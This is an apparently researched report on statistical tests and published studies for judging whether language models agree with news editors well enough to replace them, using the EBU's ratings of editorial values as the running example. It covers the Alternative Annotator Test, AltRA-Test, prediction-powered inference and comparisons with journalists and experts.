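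Collot and colleagues report a case in which ordinary accuracy favours the wrong model. Two models looked for rule violations in a set where 8.3% of items contained one. The model with 90% accuracy found 57% of the violations, while the model with 85% accuracy found 76%. A newsroom that uses a model as a first filter should also separately report sensitivity, the share of violations the model finds.

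For a ranked list that editors read from the top, top-5 overlap and NDCG work well together, because overlap is easy to understand and NDCG gives credit for near misses. Both should be reported with their chance baselines, and the EBU should calculate them for a list of the same length as the one editors will read.

If the editor sees the score itself, its value matters as well as how it ranks the articles. *M-GATE* reports the mean signed difference, which is the model's average score minus the people's, and the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference regardless of direction. Plus One and Upside Down both have a mean absolute error of 1. Plus One's signed difference is also 1, so a newsroom could subtract a point from each score and get the editors' scores. Upside Down's signed difference is 0 because its scores are too high for some articles and too low for others,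 so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not help. Weighted kappa also differs between them, at 0.79 for Plus One and 0.31 for Upside Down, but only the signed difference shows how to correct Plus One.

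## When does agreement justify replacing an editor with a model?

Qwen 72B and Mistral NeMo each had four of their top five articles in common with the EBU's editors. That could be better or worse than a typical editor would do. To find out, the EBU would need to know how many top-five articles one editor has in common with the rest of the panel. Mel and Noir do not report this figure, although they could calculate it from their data.

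### The left-out editor

The calculation leaves out one editor, averages the other editors' scores, and compares the left-out editor's top five articles with the top five from that average. It then compares the model's top five with the same average, and repeats both steps for every editor who rated enough articles. Users 06, 14 and 18 rated nearly all 30, so the EBU could start with them. If they typically share two of their top five with their colleagues, Qwen does better than an editor, but if they share four, Qwen is about average and GPT-4o, with three, falls short.

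The panel mean has to exclude the editor's own scores, which would otherwise inflate the editor's agreement with it. This effect is small in a panel of 20, but in a panel of three the editor's scores make up a third of the mean.

For correlations, the published reliability values allow a rough estimate. If all editors are about equally reliable, the expected correlation between one editor and the mean of the others is

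r = √(r₁ × rₖ₋₁)

where r₁ is the reliability of one editor's scores and rₖ₋₁ is the reliability of the average of the other k − 1 editors.

| Value | One editor against the rest, if k = 10 | If k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Diversity | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Forward-looking | 0.41 | 0.31 |

A model with a correlation of 0.45 would therefore do about as well as an editor on the forward-looking value but much worse on in-depth analysis. The true correlations between editors are probably somewhat higher, because the EBU's reliability values count differences in strictness as error, while a correlation ignores them.

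### The Alternative Annotator Test

A baseline doesn't settle how close to it a model must come, or how much of the result could be luck. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the left-out comparison into a test with a pass mark. Here are invented scores from three editors and a model for six articles:

| Article | Editor A | Editor B | Editor C | Model |
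|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Leave out Editor C first. For each article, the test measures how far the model's score and C's score are from those of A and B:

distance = √( Σ (score − hₖ)² / (m − 1) )

Here hₖ is the score given by remaining editor k, and m is the number of editors, including the one left out. On article 3, A, B and the model all gave 3, while C gave 1, so the model's distance is 0 and C's is 2. On article 2, the model and C gave the same score, so they tie. The model is closer than C on four of the six articles and ties on the other two.

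The test then calculates ρ(model), the share of articles on which the model is at least as close as the left-out editor, and ρ(editor), the share on which the editor is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.

| Left-out editor | Model closer | Editor closer | Ties | ρ(model) | ρ(editor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

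A model costs far less than an editor, so Calderon and colleagues let it be slightly worse. They subtract a margin, ε, from the editor's share. They suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for people recruited online. The model beats an editor if ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(editor) − ε, according to a t-test:

t = (ρ(editor) − ρ(model) − ε) / (s / √n)

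Here n is the number of articles, and s is the standard deviation of their scores, where an article scores +1 if the editor was closer, −1 if the model was, and 0 for a tie. A strongly negative t favours the model.

With ε = 0.2, the p-values for A, B and C are about 0.42, 0.14 and 0.005. Each p-value is the probability that the model would do at least this well if it were really worse than the editor by the full margin ε.

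Running several tests gives a model several chances to win by luck, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with

(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

For three editors, the limits are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. Under the correction, the largest p-value within its limit counts as a win, along with all smaller ones. Only the comparison with C qualifies, so the model has beaten one editor out of three. Its winning rate of 0.33 is below the pass mark of 0.5, and it fails.

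Six articles are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to run the test. For fewer than 30 articles, Calderon and colleagues recommend using the Wilcoxon signed-rank significance test instead, and preferably adding more articles. If the same pattern of scores continued for 60 articles, the model would beat both B and C and pass.

The 60 articles also show how much the margin matters. With no margin, the p-value for B would be 0.034, which is significant at the usual 0.05 level but not after the correction, so the model would fail. With a margin of 0.2 and 500 articles, the model would "beat" even Editor A, who was never further from the colleagues than the model was, because the margin allows a model to win while being slightly worse than the editor.

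With real ratings, too, the result depends on the margin. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models on ten datasets, almost every model passed on almost every dataset at margins above 0.3 and failed on almost every dataset at margins below 0.05. A newsroom should therefore choose its margin and explain the choice before it sees any results.

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 rated items. The test can run with two raters, but then it only shows which of them the model resembles more. In most of their datasets, the best model began to pass before 100 items with a margin of 0.2, while a margin of 0.1 typically required twice as many items.

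Models are compared by their average ρ(model) over the editors. The invented model's average of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks, because ties inflate it and the editors' own shares average 0.67.

For one of the ten datasets, four trained raters with backgrounds in social and political science answered yes-or-no questions about how articles on climate change were framed. Five of the six models passed, and GPT-4o beat all four raters. On expert ratings of machine-written news summaries, no model passed with instructions alone, but two passed after the researchers added four rated examples to the prompt. The EBU's prompts contain no rated examples.

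### When most scores are the same

The test also showed a weakness on the news summaries. The experts gave 89% of them the top score for consistency with the original article, and the small model Mistral-7B passed on this quality largely because it also gave the top score most of the time. Its scores for the summaries overall correlated with the experts' at only 0.12.

A model that always answered 0 on diversity could benefit in the same way, because it would tie with an editor every time the editor gave 0. Calderon and colleagues propose giving articles with rare scores more weight by weighting each article by the total number of articles divided by the number with the same majority score.

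Suppose that, of 30 articles, sixteen have a majority score of 0, six have a 1, four have a 2, two have a 3 and two have a 4. Each article with a 0 then has a weight of 1.9, and each article with a 4 has a weight of 15. A model can no longer do well by always answering 0. But a few articles now determine much of the result, and by Calderon and colleagues' formula the 30 articles carry only as much information as 17 unweighted ones.

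### Panels whose members rated different articles

The Alternative Annotator Test compares the model with named editors, each of whom must have rated a fair number of articles. Many panels do not work like that. Omar and colleagues, who include all three of the original test's inventors, designed AltRA-Test for panels whose members rated different articles. It needs at least three scores per article but not the names of the people who gave them. It repeats the following steps several hundred times:

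1. Draw a random sample of articles, as many as there are in the set. The same article can come up more than once.
2. For each article, draw three of the editors' scores at random.
3. Make a copy of these scores and replace one score per article with the model's.
4. Calculate the agreement among the all-human scores, R(human), and among the mixed scores, R(mixed). Omar and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha.
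5. Calculate R(mixed) − R(human) + ε.

The model passes if the last result is above 0 in at least about 95% of the rounds. This means that replacing one editor's score with the model's must not reduce agreement by more than the margin, even allowing for chance variation between rounds.

The margin grows with the editors' own disagreement. For three scores per article it is

ε = 0.1 × (1 − R(human))

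If the editors' agreement is 0.6, the margin is 0.04, so agreement may fall to 0.56. If it is 0.2, the margin is 0.08 and agreement may fall to 0.12. At 0.05 the margin is 0.095, which would allow agreement to fall below the level expected by chance.

When human agreement is very low, even a useless model can pass the test. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that scored at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human agreement was below 0.05, in 6% to 12% when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and never when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. They advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2, which leaves a margin of safety.

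Simulations can also check the test's results, because the researchers know the right answer for every item. With 200 items, AltRA-Test passed 98% of the simulated models that made fewer errors than the human raters and about 1% of those that made more. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the models that made fewer errors. A model that always gave the most common score passed only when agreement among the human raters was close to zero, so AltRA-Test is less vulnerable to data in which most scores are zero.

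### How often models pass

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, for a total of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 combinations (35.3%). With the best prompt for each model, they passed in 95 (47.3%). The higher figure somewhat overstates the models' performance, because a model with several prompts has several chances to pass by luck.

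Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 9 of 17. Models that passed with 300 items usually needed only about 100.

Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. All eleven text models passed at guessing the star rating that went with a restaurant review, two passed at judging the quality of news summaries, and none passed at judging how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer felt. People agreed very closely about loneliness, at 0.90, which set a high standard for a replacement. Agreement among people therefore does not guarantee that a model will agree with them.

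None of the 20 datasets concerned editorial values. The results are a good reason to expect that a model might pass on one of the PSA's values and fail on another, but they don't show which values those would be.

The two tests can also disagree. Omar and colleagues could run both in 94 cases, using a margin of 0.1 for the older test, and the verdicts matched in 68. On a dataset about irony, nine of the eleven models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. Irony has no answer key either, so nobody knows which test was right. On a set of images with known correct labels, AltRA-Test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

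### What the EBU's ratings allow

The EBU has enough editors for the Alternative Annotator Test but too few articles. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the editor it is compared with. Because so many scores are 0, the two might tie on 18 of the 30 articles and each be closer to the other editors' scores on six. With a margin of 0.2, the p-value would be about 0.05 before correcting for multiple comparisons. If the comparisons with the other editors gave the same result, the model would fail after the correction, even though it is as good as they are. With 100 articles and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.001, and the model would pass even after correcting for comparisons with 15 editors.

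Many of the EBU's editors also rated fewer than 30 articles, and the test cannot be applied to the editor who rated only one.

AltRA-Test handles the gaps better. It needs only three scores per article on each value, no matter who gave them, and each article has about 20. There are still too few articles, and two of the four values may still not meet the requirement that human agreement reach 0.2.

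The EBU's published figures give a range for the reliability of a single editor's scores, which is usually close to Krippendorff's alpha. The estimate stays above 0.2 for in-depth analysis and cross-border relevance, however many editors Mel and Noir kept in their calculation. It falls below 0.2 for the forward-looking value if they kept 12 or more, and for diversity if they kept 16 or more. These estimates cover only the editors who completed enough ratings. The EBU could calculate alpha directly from all the editors' ratings before deciding whether to run the test.

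If agreement on a value is too low, a better model will not help. The EBU would first have to improve the guide or train the editors, or accept that the value is a matter of opinion.

Both tests would have been more informative if the editors had spread their ratings over more articles. They gave far more ratings per article than a test of replacement needs. With three ratings per article on each value, the same number of ratings would have covered roughly 185 to 205 articles instead of 30. However, the mean of three editors' ratings would be much less reliable for each article, which would weaken the top-five comparison. The Alternative Annotator Test would also require the same few editors to rate a large share of the articles, while AltRA-Test would let the EBU divide the articles among all 27 editors.

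The EBU would need to test each value separately. A pass would support less than Mel and Noir suggest when they write of matching the collective judgement of a team, because both tests compare the model with only one editor. That is a low standard for the forward-looking value, on which one editor's scores are unreliable. A newsroom where a single editor chooses the stories might lose nothing by using a model that passed, but one that averages several editors' scores would probably get worse ratings if it replaced them all with one model.

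### Passing while ignoring a minority

A model does well on both tests by capturing what the editors have in common. For example, five editors might give the report on a Russian-language school in Latvia 0 for diversity, and five might give it 5. A model that gives it 2 agrees with none of them, yet it is closer to the other nine editors than whichever editor is left out. If we leave out an editor who gave 0, the model's distance from the other nine is 2.6 and the editor's is 3.7. If we leave out an editor who gave 5, the distances are 2.5 and 3.7.

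This follows from how the test measures distance, which lets a compromise score count as agreement. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gave the panel mean would be at least as close to the other editors' scores as any editor is, on every article. If the test counted identical scores instead, the model's 2 would match none of the editors' scores, and the model would do worse than all ten editors.

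A model can also pass by matching the majority's views. Omar and colleagues simulated panels with a larger and a smaller group that held different views. Models that reproduced the larger group's views usually passed, but when that group dominated, models that reproduced the smaller group's views rarely did, even if they made fewer errors in doing so than people made.

They propose running the test separately for each group of raters, and tried this on 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when the test used everyone's ratings. The researchers then divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, passed in every group. The other three failed narrowly among Latinx raters. With 13 groups, some narrow failures could be due to chance, but three models failing in the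 same group is worth investigating.

The EBU could group its editors by region, language or type of broadcaster. Each group would need at least three scores for every article in its test, so 27 editors would allow only a few broad groups. The EBU would also have to recruit editors from the communities the diversity value is meant to serve, because the panel's scores would not reflect views that none of its editors hold.

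When there are no group labels, Omar and colleagues suggest a stricter version that also fails a model if it raises agreement too much, because unusually uniform scores can hide real differences of opinion. This version is much harder to pass. In simulations with 200 items, only 36% of models that were exactly as error-prone as people passed.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a different adjustment for the older test, which is to give more weight to particular raters, or to items on which a single rater noticed something the others missed. For the PSA, that could mean giving extra weight to an article when one editor recognises an under-reported community. Deciding whose judgement deserves the extra weight would itself be an editorial decision.

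### Correcting a model with a small sample of editors' ratings

A model that fails can still be useful if editors rate a small random sample of stories and use it to correct the rest. Calderon and colleagues cite several methods for this, of which prediction-powered inference is among the best known. In its simplest form it estimates an average:

corrected average = model's average for all stories + (editors' average − model's average, both for the sample)

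Suppose the EBU wants to know how much in-depth analysis the exchange received on a day with 3,000 stories. The model scores all of them and averages 2.6. Editors rate a random 100 and average 1.9, while the model averages 2.5 on the same 100. The model's average on that sample is 0.6 too high, so the corrected average for all 3,000 stories is 2.6 − 0.6, or 2.0.

The editors' 100 ratings would have given an estimate of 1.9 without the model. The advantage of using both is a smaller margin of error:

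standard error = √( s²(model) / N + s²(difference) / n )

Here s(model) is the standard deviation of the model's scores for all N stories, and s(difference) is the standard deviation of the difference between the editors' and the model's scores in the sample of n. With invented but plausible values of 1.0 and 0.9, the standard error is 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 2.2. If the editors' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, their ratings alone would give a standard error of 0.12, and they would have to rate about 170 stories to match the combined estimate.

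How much work the model saves depends on how closely its scores follow the editors'. If the correlation between the two sets of diversity scores were only 0.35, the gap between them would vary more than the editors' scores do, and adding the model would make the estimate worse. Giving the model's scores less weight avoids this but also reduces the work saved.

The method works even if the model is badly biased, as long as the sample is random. A sample of stories that editors chose to open would not work, because it would leave out stories the model had kept them from seeing.

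However, the correction fixes the average, not individual scores. Subtracting 0.6 from every score leaves the stories in the same order, so editors who read from the top of the list would see no difference. A threshold would need adjusting, and the same approach can help. If the model gives 20% of all stories a score of 3 or more, and in the sample it scores 19 stories that high while editors score 14 that high, the corrected share is 15%.

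Changing the order of the list requires a separate correction for each kind of story. For example, the model might score reports about poverty 0.9 lower on diversity than editors do, but score other stories about right. Adding 0.9 to the poverty reports' scores would move some of them up the list. But a random sample of 100 stories might contain only three or four poverty reports, too few to estimate the correction reliably, so editors would need to rate more of them.

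Omar and colleagues point out that methods of this kind do not determine whether replacing people is justified. The methods do make that decision less urgent, because editors keep rating a sample of articles and can see how far the model's scores are from their own.

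## What have other comparisons of models with journalists and experts found?

In other comparisons, models agreed with people fairly well about whether an article attacks someone, but poorly about whether a story lead is worth a reporter's time. Few of the human raters were editors, so these studies are better evidence of which kinds of judgement are difficult for models than of how the EBU's models would compare with another panel.

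### Features that raters can point to

Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4o with three people on 352 articles from 34 Italian news sites. They wanted to automate part of the work of organisations that rate publishers' reliability. They took five criteria from one such organisation, the Global Disinformation Index, and added a sixth, the type of article (such as straight news or satire). The people and the model gave 6,081 answers in total.

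Two of the three raters worked in the media and communication unit of the researchers' department, and the third was a doctoral student in data science. Two raters read each article and could consult each other when in doubt, which probably raised their agreement. The researchers removed the names of publishers and authors so that reputation would not influence the raters, which is harder to prevent when a model rates whole outlets.

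| Criterion | Articles on which both people agreed | Model's kappa with them |
|---|---|---|
| Negative targeting of a person or group | 91% | 0.71 |
| Sensational language | 79% | 0.17 |
| Bias | 77% | 0.21 |
| Headline accuracy | 68% | Below 0.4 |
| Type of article | Not reported | Above 0.4 |
| Summary of the main facts at the start | Not reported | About 0.4 |

The kappas cover only articles on which the two people gave the same answer. This makes the model look better, because it leaves out the articles that people found hardest. For headline accuracy, 108 of the 340 articles were left out.

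The model did much better on negative targeting than on identifying a summary at the start of an article, even though a summary is easy to see and negative targeting takes more interpretation. This may be partly due to how kappa is calculated. If nearly all the articles open with a summary, a few disagreements are enough to make kappa low, as happened with the eye examination that almost all the dogs passed.

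*Leveraging Large Language Models for News Values Analysis*, by Cheema, Azimi and colleagues, had models mark passages that express four news values, the qualities that make an event newsworthy. Eliteness, for example, means the presence of influential people or organisations. Two people with computer science backgrounds marked the same 20 articles, half from Reuters and half fake news. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.41 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.76 between articles, although both followed the same guidelines.

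Cheema and colleagues measured the models' agreement with each person by F1, which combines two shares:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's markings that match the person's, and recall is the share of the person's markings that the model found. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen2, did much better when its prompt contained two worked examples. Each cell gives Qwen2's F1 with one annotator, then with the other.

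| News value | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Eliteness | 0.21 and 0.29 | 0.64 and 0.72 |
| Geographical proximity | 0.25 and 0.27 | 0.63 and 0.72 |
| Timeliness | 0.40 and 0.35 | 0.67 and 0.43 |
| Sentiment | 0.04 and 0.03 | 0.53 and 0.55 |

Qwen2 could probably recognise a negative sentence despite its F1 of 0.04 for sentiment. It may have scored so low because it marked different stretches of text from the annotators, and the examples would have shown it what to mark. Llama 3 scored 0.00 on two of the values without examples, but about 0.6 on one of those two with examples. Adding a few rated articles to the EBU's prompts would be an obvious experiment.

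The result for timeliness depends heavily on which annotator is used as the reference. With only one annotator, Cheema and colleagues could have reported either 0.67 or 0.43 for the same model.

### Bias, tone and neutrality

GPT-4o's low kappas for bias and sensational language in the Italian study came mostly from small differences of degree. Both questions had four possible answers, which for language ranged from "sensational" to "neutral". Both people rated the language of 188 articles as fully neutral. The model gave 82 of these the same rating and rated 96 one step more sensational. It was also more sensitive to bias than the people were.

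When Pratelli and colleagues reduced the four answer options to two, kappa rose from 0.17 to 0.55 for sensational language and from 0.21 to 0.48 for bias. Merging the two most neutral options would by itself bring agreement to 178 of the 188 articles. A newsroom could use the two-option version to flag sensational stories, but if it wanted to rank stories by tone, the model would still disagree with people about degree. The improved figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers changed the options after studying the disagreements and tested the new version on the same articles.

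*A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) used the same measure for agreement between people and agreement with a model, which makes the two easier to compare. Two people labelled the stance of news coverage of the war in Ukraine and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77. Microsoft's phi-4 agreed with them noticeably less, with a kappa of 0.62 for one person and 0.58 for the other.

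Newer models have come closer to experts on neutrality when given much more guidance. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on chatbots' answers to questions about politics and current events. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals helped write the standards. The neutrality standard uses a flowchart that sorts questions by type and gives rules for each type. For instance, an answer to a loaded question should correct the false premise without leaning too far the other way.

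At least two domain specialists labelled each item in the final test, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers had refined the judges' instructions on separate items. The F1 values here are unweighted averages across the possible answers.

| Judgement | Experts with one another (alpha) | AI judge with final labels (F1) | The judge's approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cited outlet state-controlled? | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
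| Is the answer neutral? | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Is the claim supported? | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Which of six types is the source? | 0.83 | 0.75 | |
| Does the answer lean left, right or neither way? | 0.65 | 0.73 | |

The last column helps compare the judges with the experts on the yes-or-no questions. If a judge's errors are evenly split between wrong yeses and wrong noes, its kappa is twice the average F1 in that column, minus 1. Under that assumption, the judge agreed with the final labels on neutrality about as well as two experts agreed with each other. This doesn't quite make the judge equal to an expert. A senior expert reviewed the final labels, so they are probably more consistent than one specialist's opinion, and a specialist might agree with them more closely than with a colleague.

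The experts also agreed with each other more about source type after the researchers revised the guidelines, with alpha rising from 0.74 to 0.82 on the items used for development.

### Whether a claim is true

The experts in Wilde and colleagues' test agreed much less on fact-checking than on neutrality, even though fact-checking looks more objective. They mostly disagreed about how strictly to read a claim, not about the underlying facts. One claim was that most countries openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two fact-checkers can find the same government statements and still disagree on whether they amount to "most".

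The AI judge tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that in 60% of them the judge was right or had identified a real ambiguity. For example, the experts had accepted a claim that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, but some remained.

Counting such a case as an error would understate how good the model is. Some disagreements between the EBU's models and its editors could be of the same kind. A reviewer could find out by checking those cases against the articles, at least for the features that have a right answer.

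### Whether a story matters

The trade-press study by Hagar and colleagues is the closest to the work of selecting news, and its two parts had very different results. In the first part, three of the authors rated the newsworthiness of 75 uses of AI in newsrooms, taken from 20 articles, on a scale from 1 to 5. Depending on the model, 72% to 92% of the models' ratings were within one point of the three authors' average.

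Those percentages are less impressive than they seem because the average human scores varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.67 according to the published error figures. If those scores followed a bell curve, a program that gave every item the overall human average would be within one point about 86% of the time. Its squared errors would also be smaller than those of any of the five models, all of which tended to score too high.

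The models' ratings partly reflected the order of the people's ratings, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.52 with the people's average. The three people hardly agreed with one another (kappas for pairs of raters were between 0.03 and 0.29), so no model could have matched all three closely.

The second part was a week-long field test in which one of the authors, a reporter on this beat, rated a sample of the leads that o3 had found. The model's average rating was close to the reporter's (3.27 against 3.47), but its ratings of individual leads were within one point of the reporter's only 46.7% of the time. Two raters picking scores from 1 to 5 at random would be that close 52% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 15 rated leads. If that was the sample size, the true figure could be anywhere between about 21% and 73%, so the test cannot show that the model was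 worse than guessing, but it gives little reason to trust the model's individual ratings.

Hagar and colleagues also found that the model overrated vague but technically interesting leads, such as a mention of "AI-driven investigative tools", when the reporter wanted far more concrete detail. It underrated practical uses with a clear effect on a newsroom. The prompt may have contributed to the high ratings for vague leads. Its criteria for newsworthiness were relevance, impact, potential for controversy and whether a general audience would understand the story, with the last one counting double. It had no instruction to prefer leads with specific details, although one would be easy to add.

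The researchers counted ratings of 4 or 5 as high. The reporter gave high ratings to only half of the leads that the model rated high, and the model missed half of the leads that the reporter rated high. Those misses would be serious in a filter that hid every lead the model rated below 4.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar kind of judgment by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

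### Settling disagreements between experts

Pratelli and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a tiebreaker. They selected 56 cases across four criteria in which the two people had clearly disagreed, either by giving opposite answers to a yes-or-no question or by choosing answers at least two steps apart. People then re-examined these cases to decide on the right answer, but found 12 too close to call.

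| Criterion | Clear disagreements | Too close to call | Model gave the answer later judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative targeting | 30 | 12 | 18 of 18 |
| Headline accuracy | 11 | 0 | 9 of 11 |
| Sensational language | 11 | 0 | 7 of 11 |
| Bias | 4 | 0 | 4 of 4 |

The result for negative targeting is striking because random guessing would get nine of the 18 right on average. But the researchers do not say whether the people who settled the cases had already seen the model's answers, which could have influenced their decisions.

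The four bias cases are also weaker evidence because the model chose an answer between those of the two people, and the later review chose the same one. If one person says "biased" and the other says "quite unbiased", "quite biased" is a natural compromise that a model could reach without understanding the article especially well.

The test also includes only 26 of the 259 disagreements between people on the three criteria with four answers, because the rest were too small. Editors who can't decide between a 2 and a 3 for diversity would learn little from it. When editors disagree about whether an article contains a personal testimony, a model could be more useful by quoting the passage it relied on, so they could check it themselves.

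### Does agreement fall as criteria require more judgement?

Within some studies, models agreed with people more closely when the task depended on identifiable features of an article than when it depended on judgement. The trade-press study is the clearest case because the same models did both kinds of task. In that study, o3 reached an F1 of 0.94 at finding the uses of AI that an article mentioned, but its ratings of how newsworthy those uses were had a correlation of only 0.52 with people's ratings. The EBU study fits this pattern, since its models came closest to editors on in-depth analysis, the value with the most countable features.

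Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but they mostly failed to pick better questions.

The pattern has too many exceptions to be a rule. Models did better at rating neutrality than at spotting a summary at the start of an article, although neutrality takes more judgement. Experts agreed less about whether claims were supported than about whether answers were neutral. In both exceptions, agreement seems to depend on how completely the decision is spelled out. For example, raters had a flowchart that covered loaded questions, but no guidance on how many countries count as "most".

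Splitting an overall judgement into parts can help for the same reason. In *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025), people and models chose the better of two articles about the same event. GPT-4 agreed with people on 53% of 283 comparisons when it gave a single overall verdict, little better than guessing. Its agreement rose to 72% when it compared the articles on six qualities, including importance, readability and objectivity. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 59% to 69%. This supports the PSA's approach of scoring separate features, though the studies of essay marking gave mixed results.

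Rules for importance are harder to write because importance, like "under-reported", depends on facts outside the article. A reporter deciding whether to pursue a lead, for example, considers what competitors have published and whether anyone will agree to be interviewed.

### Do newer models narrow the gap?

The trade-press study is the only one of these that tested an EBU model alongside newer ones on the same news task. GPT-4o's ratings of newsworthiness had a correlation of 0.23 with the average human rating, while o3, released about a year later, reached 0.52. The difference could be due to chance, because with so few items the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, running from about −0.05 to 0.48 for GPT-4o and from 0.32 to 0.67 for o3.

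GPT-5, though newer than o3, did no better, with a correlation of 0.48. It also produced the most false alarms when looking for uses of AI, 24 against o3's seven. The researchers gave all the models the same prompt, which they had refined on articles from the same collection, so GPT-5 might have done better with a prompt written for it.

Wilde and colleagues' AI judges used models from late 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The judges' good results on neutrality can't be credited to newer models alone, because the judges also had detailed rules refined against experts' labels. Giving GPT-4o the same rules would separate the two effects.

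*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of 1,270 criteria for judging texts such as jokes, patents and news homepages. One model labels texts according to a criterion, and a second model infers the criterion from the labelled texts and writes it down. The first model then applies this inferred criterion to new texts, and the researchers check whether the labels match those it gives under the original criterion.

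Across 14 models of different sizes, 321 criteria passed between models about as well as simple mechanical rules did. For another 884, transfer between models was still improving as the models became more capable. For the remaining 65, about 5%, it levelled off. GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14, did not bring any of the 65 up to the level of the mechanical rules.

News homepages were among the four kinds of text where such plateaus occurred. Many of the 65 criteria depended on identities and social groups, or on information outside the text. People don't necessarily find these criteria difficult. Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies that measured human agreement on 37 of them, and people agreed at least moderately on about three quarters of those.

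This is only indirect evidence about editors, because the experiment tests whether models can pass a criterion to one another, not whether they agree with a newsroom. It suggests that "under-reported" could remain difficult for models even after they have become very good at counting sources. Examples may not solve the problem, since adding four labelled texts to a definition made little difference on average across 449 criteria, whereas Cheema and colleagues saw large gains on their 20 articles.

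A model can also get better at the work itself while its agreement with experts stays low. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models on the results of the machine-learning experiments they designed, not on whether experts liked the designs. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human attempts with less than half as much computing. Editorial values have no equivalent result to measure.

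### Why the studies can't be ranked against one another

A kappa of 0.71 for negative targeting and an F1 of 0.72 for eliteness can't be compared directly, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and F1 does not. Pratelli and colleagues also left out every article on which the people disagreed, while Cheema and colleagues compared the model with each annotator separately.

The models also judged different things. Some rated whole articles, while others marked passages, checked single claims or rated leads that a model had already extracted and summarised. Chatbot answers may be easier to judge for neutrality than published journalism, where the choice of whom to interview can create a slant.

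The most important difference may be who the raters were. Communication staff, computer scientists and a reporter who helped build the tool don't share one professional standard. Wilde and colleagues recruited experienced journalists, but their rules concern how a chatbot should answer a question, not which stories a broadcaster should choose. None of these studies had a panel of working editors rate published stories, so the EBU's data is unusual even though it covers few articles.

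Pratelli et al. and Mel and Noir both tested GPT-4o and published their datasets. Anyone could have a newer model rate the same Italian and European articles and see on which criteria its ratings are closer to people's than GPT-4o's were. The test would also need some new articles, because the newer model's training data may include the published answers.

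## Can a model agree with editors for the wrong reasons?

A model can match editors' scores while relying on different cues. Suppose a model gave high scores for in-depth analysis to every article from broadcasters known for their investigations. It might agree with the panel fairly well on 30 articles, because such broadcasters do publish more in-depth work. But it would overrate their weather reports and underrate an excellent investigation by a small regional station.

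### Recognising an outlet by its address

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in ratings of whole news outlets. They gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose analysts rate news sites against written criteria.

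The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites, where GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected about a third.

The researchers then gave the models only the web addresses, without the homepages. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the models kept most of their advantage over guessing without reading the sites.

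Each model also listed keywords to explain its ratings. Keywords for unreliable ratings often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", while those for reliable ratings often included "local news". Loru and colleagues conclude that models may depend on word associations and on what they learned about outlets in training. They call the result "epistemia", defined as "the illusion of knowledge emerging when surface plausibility replaces verification". One of the researchers says in Scientific American that models correlate where humans judge.

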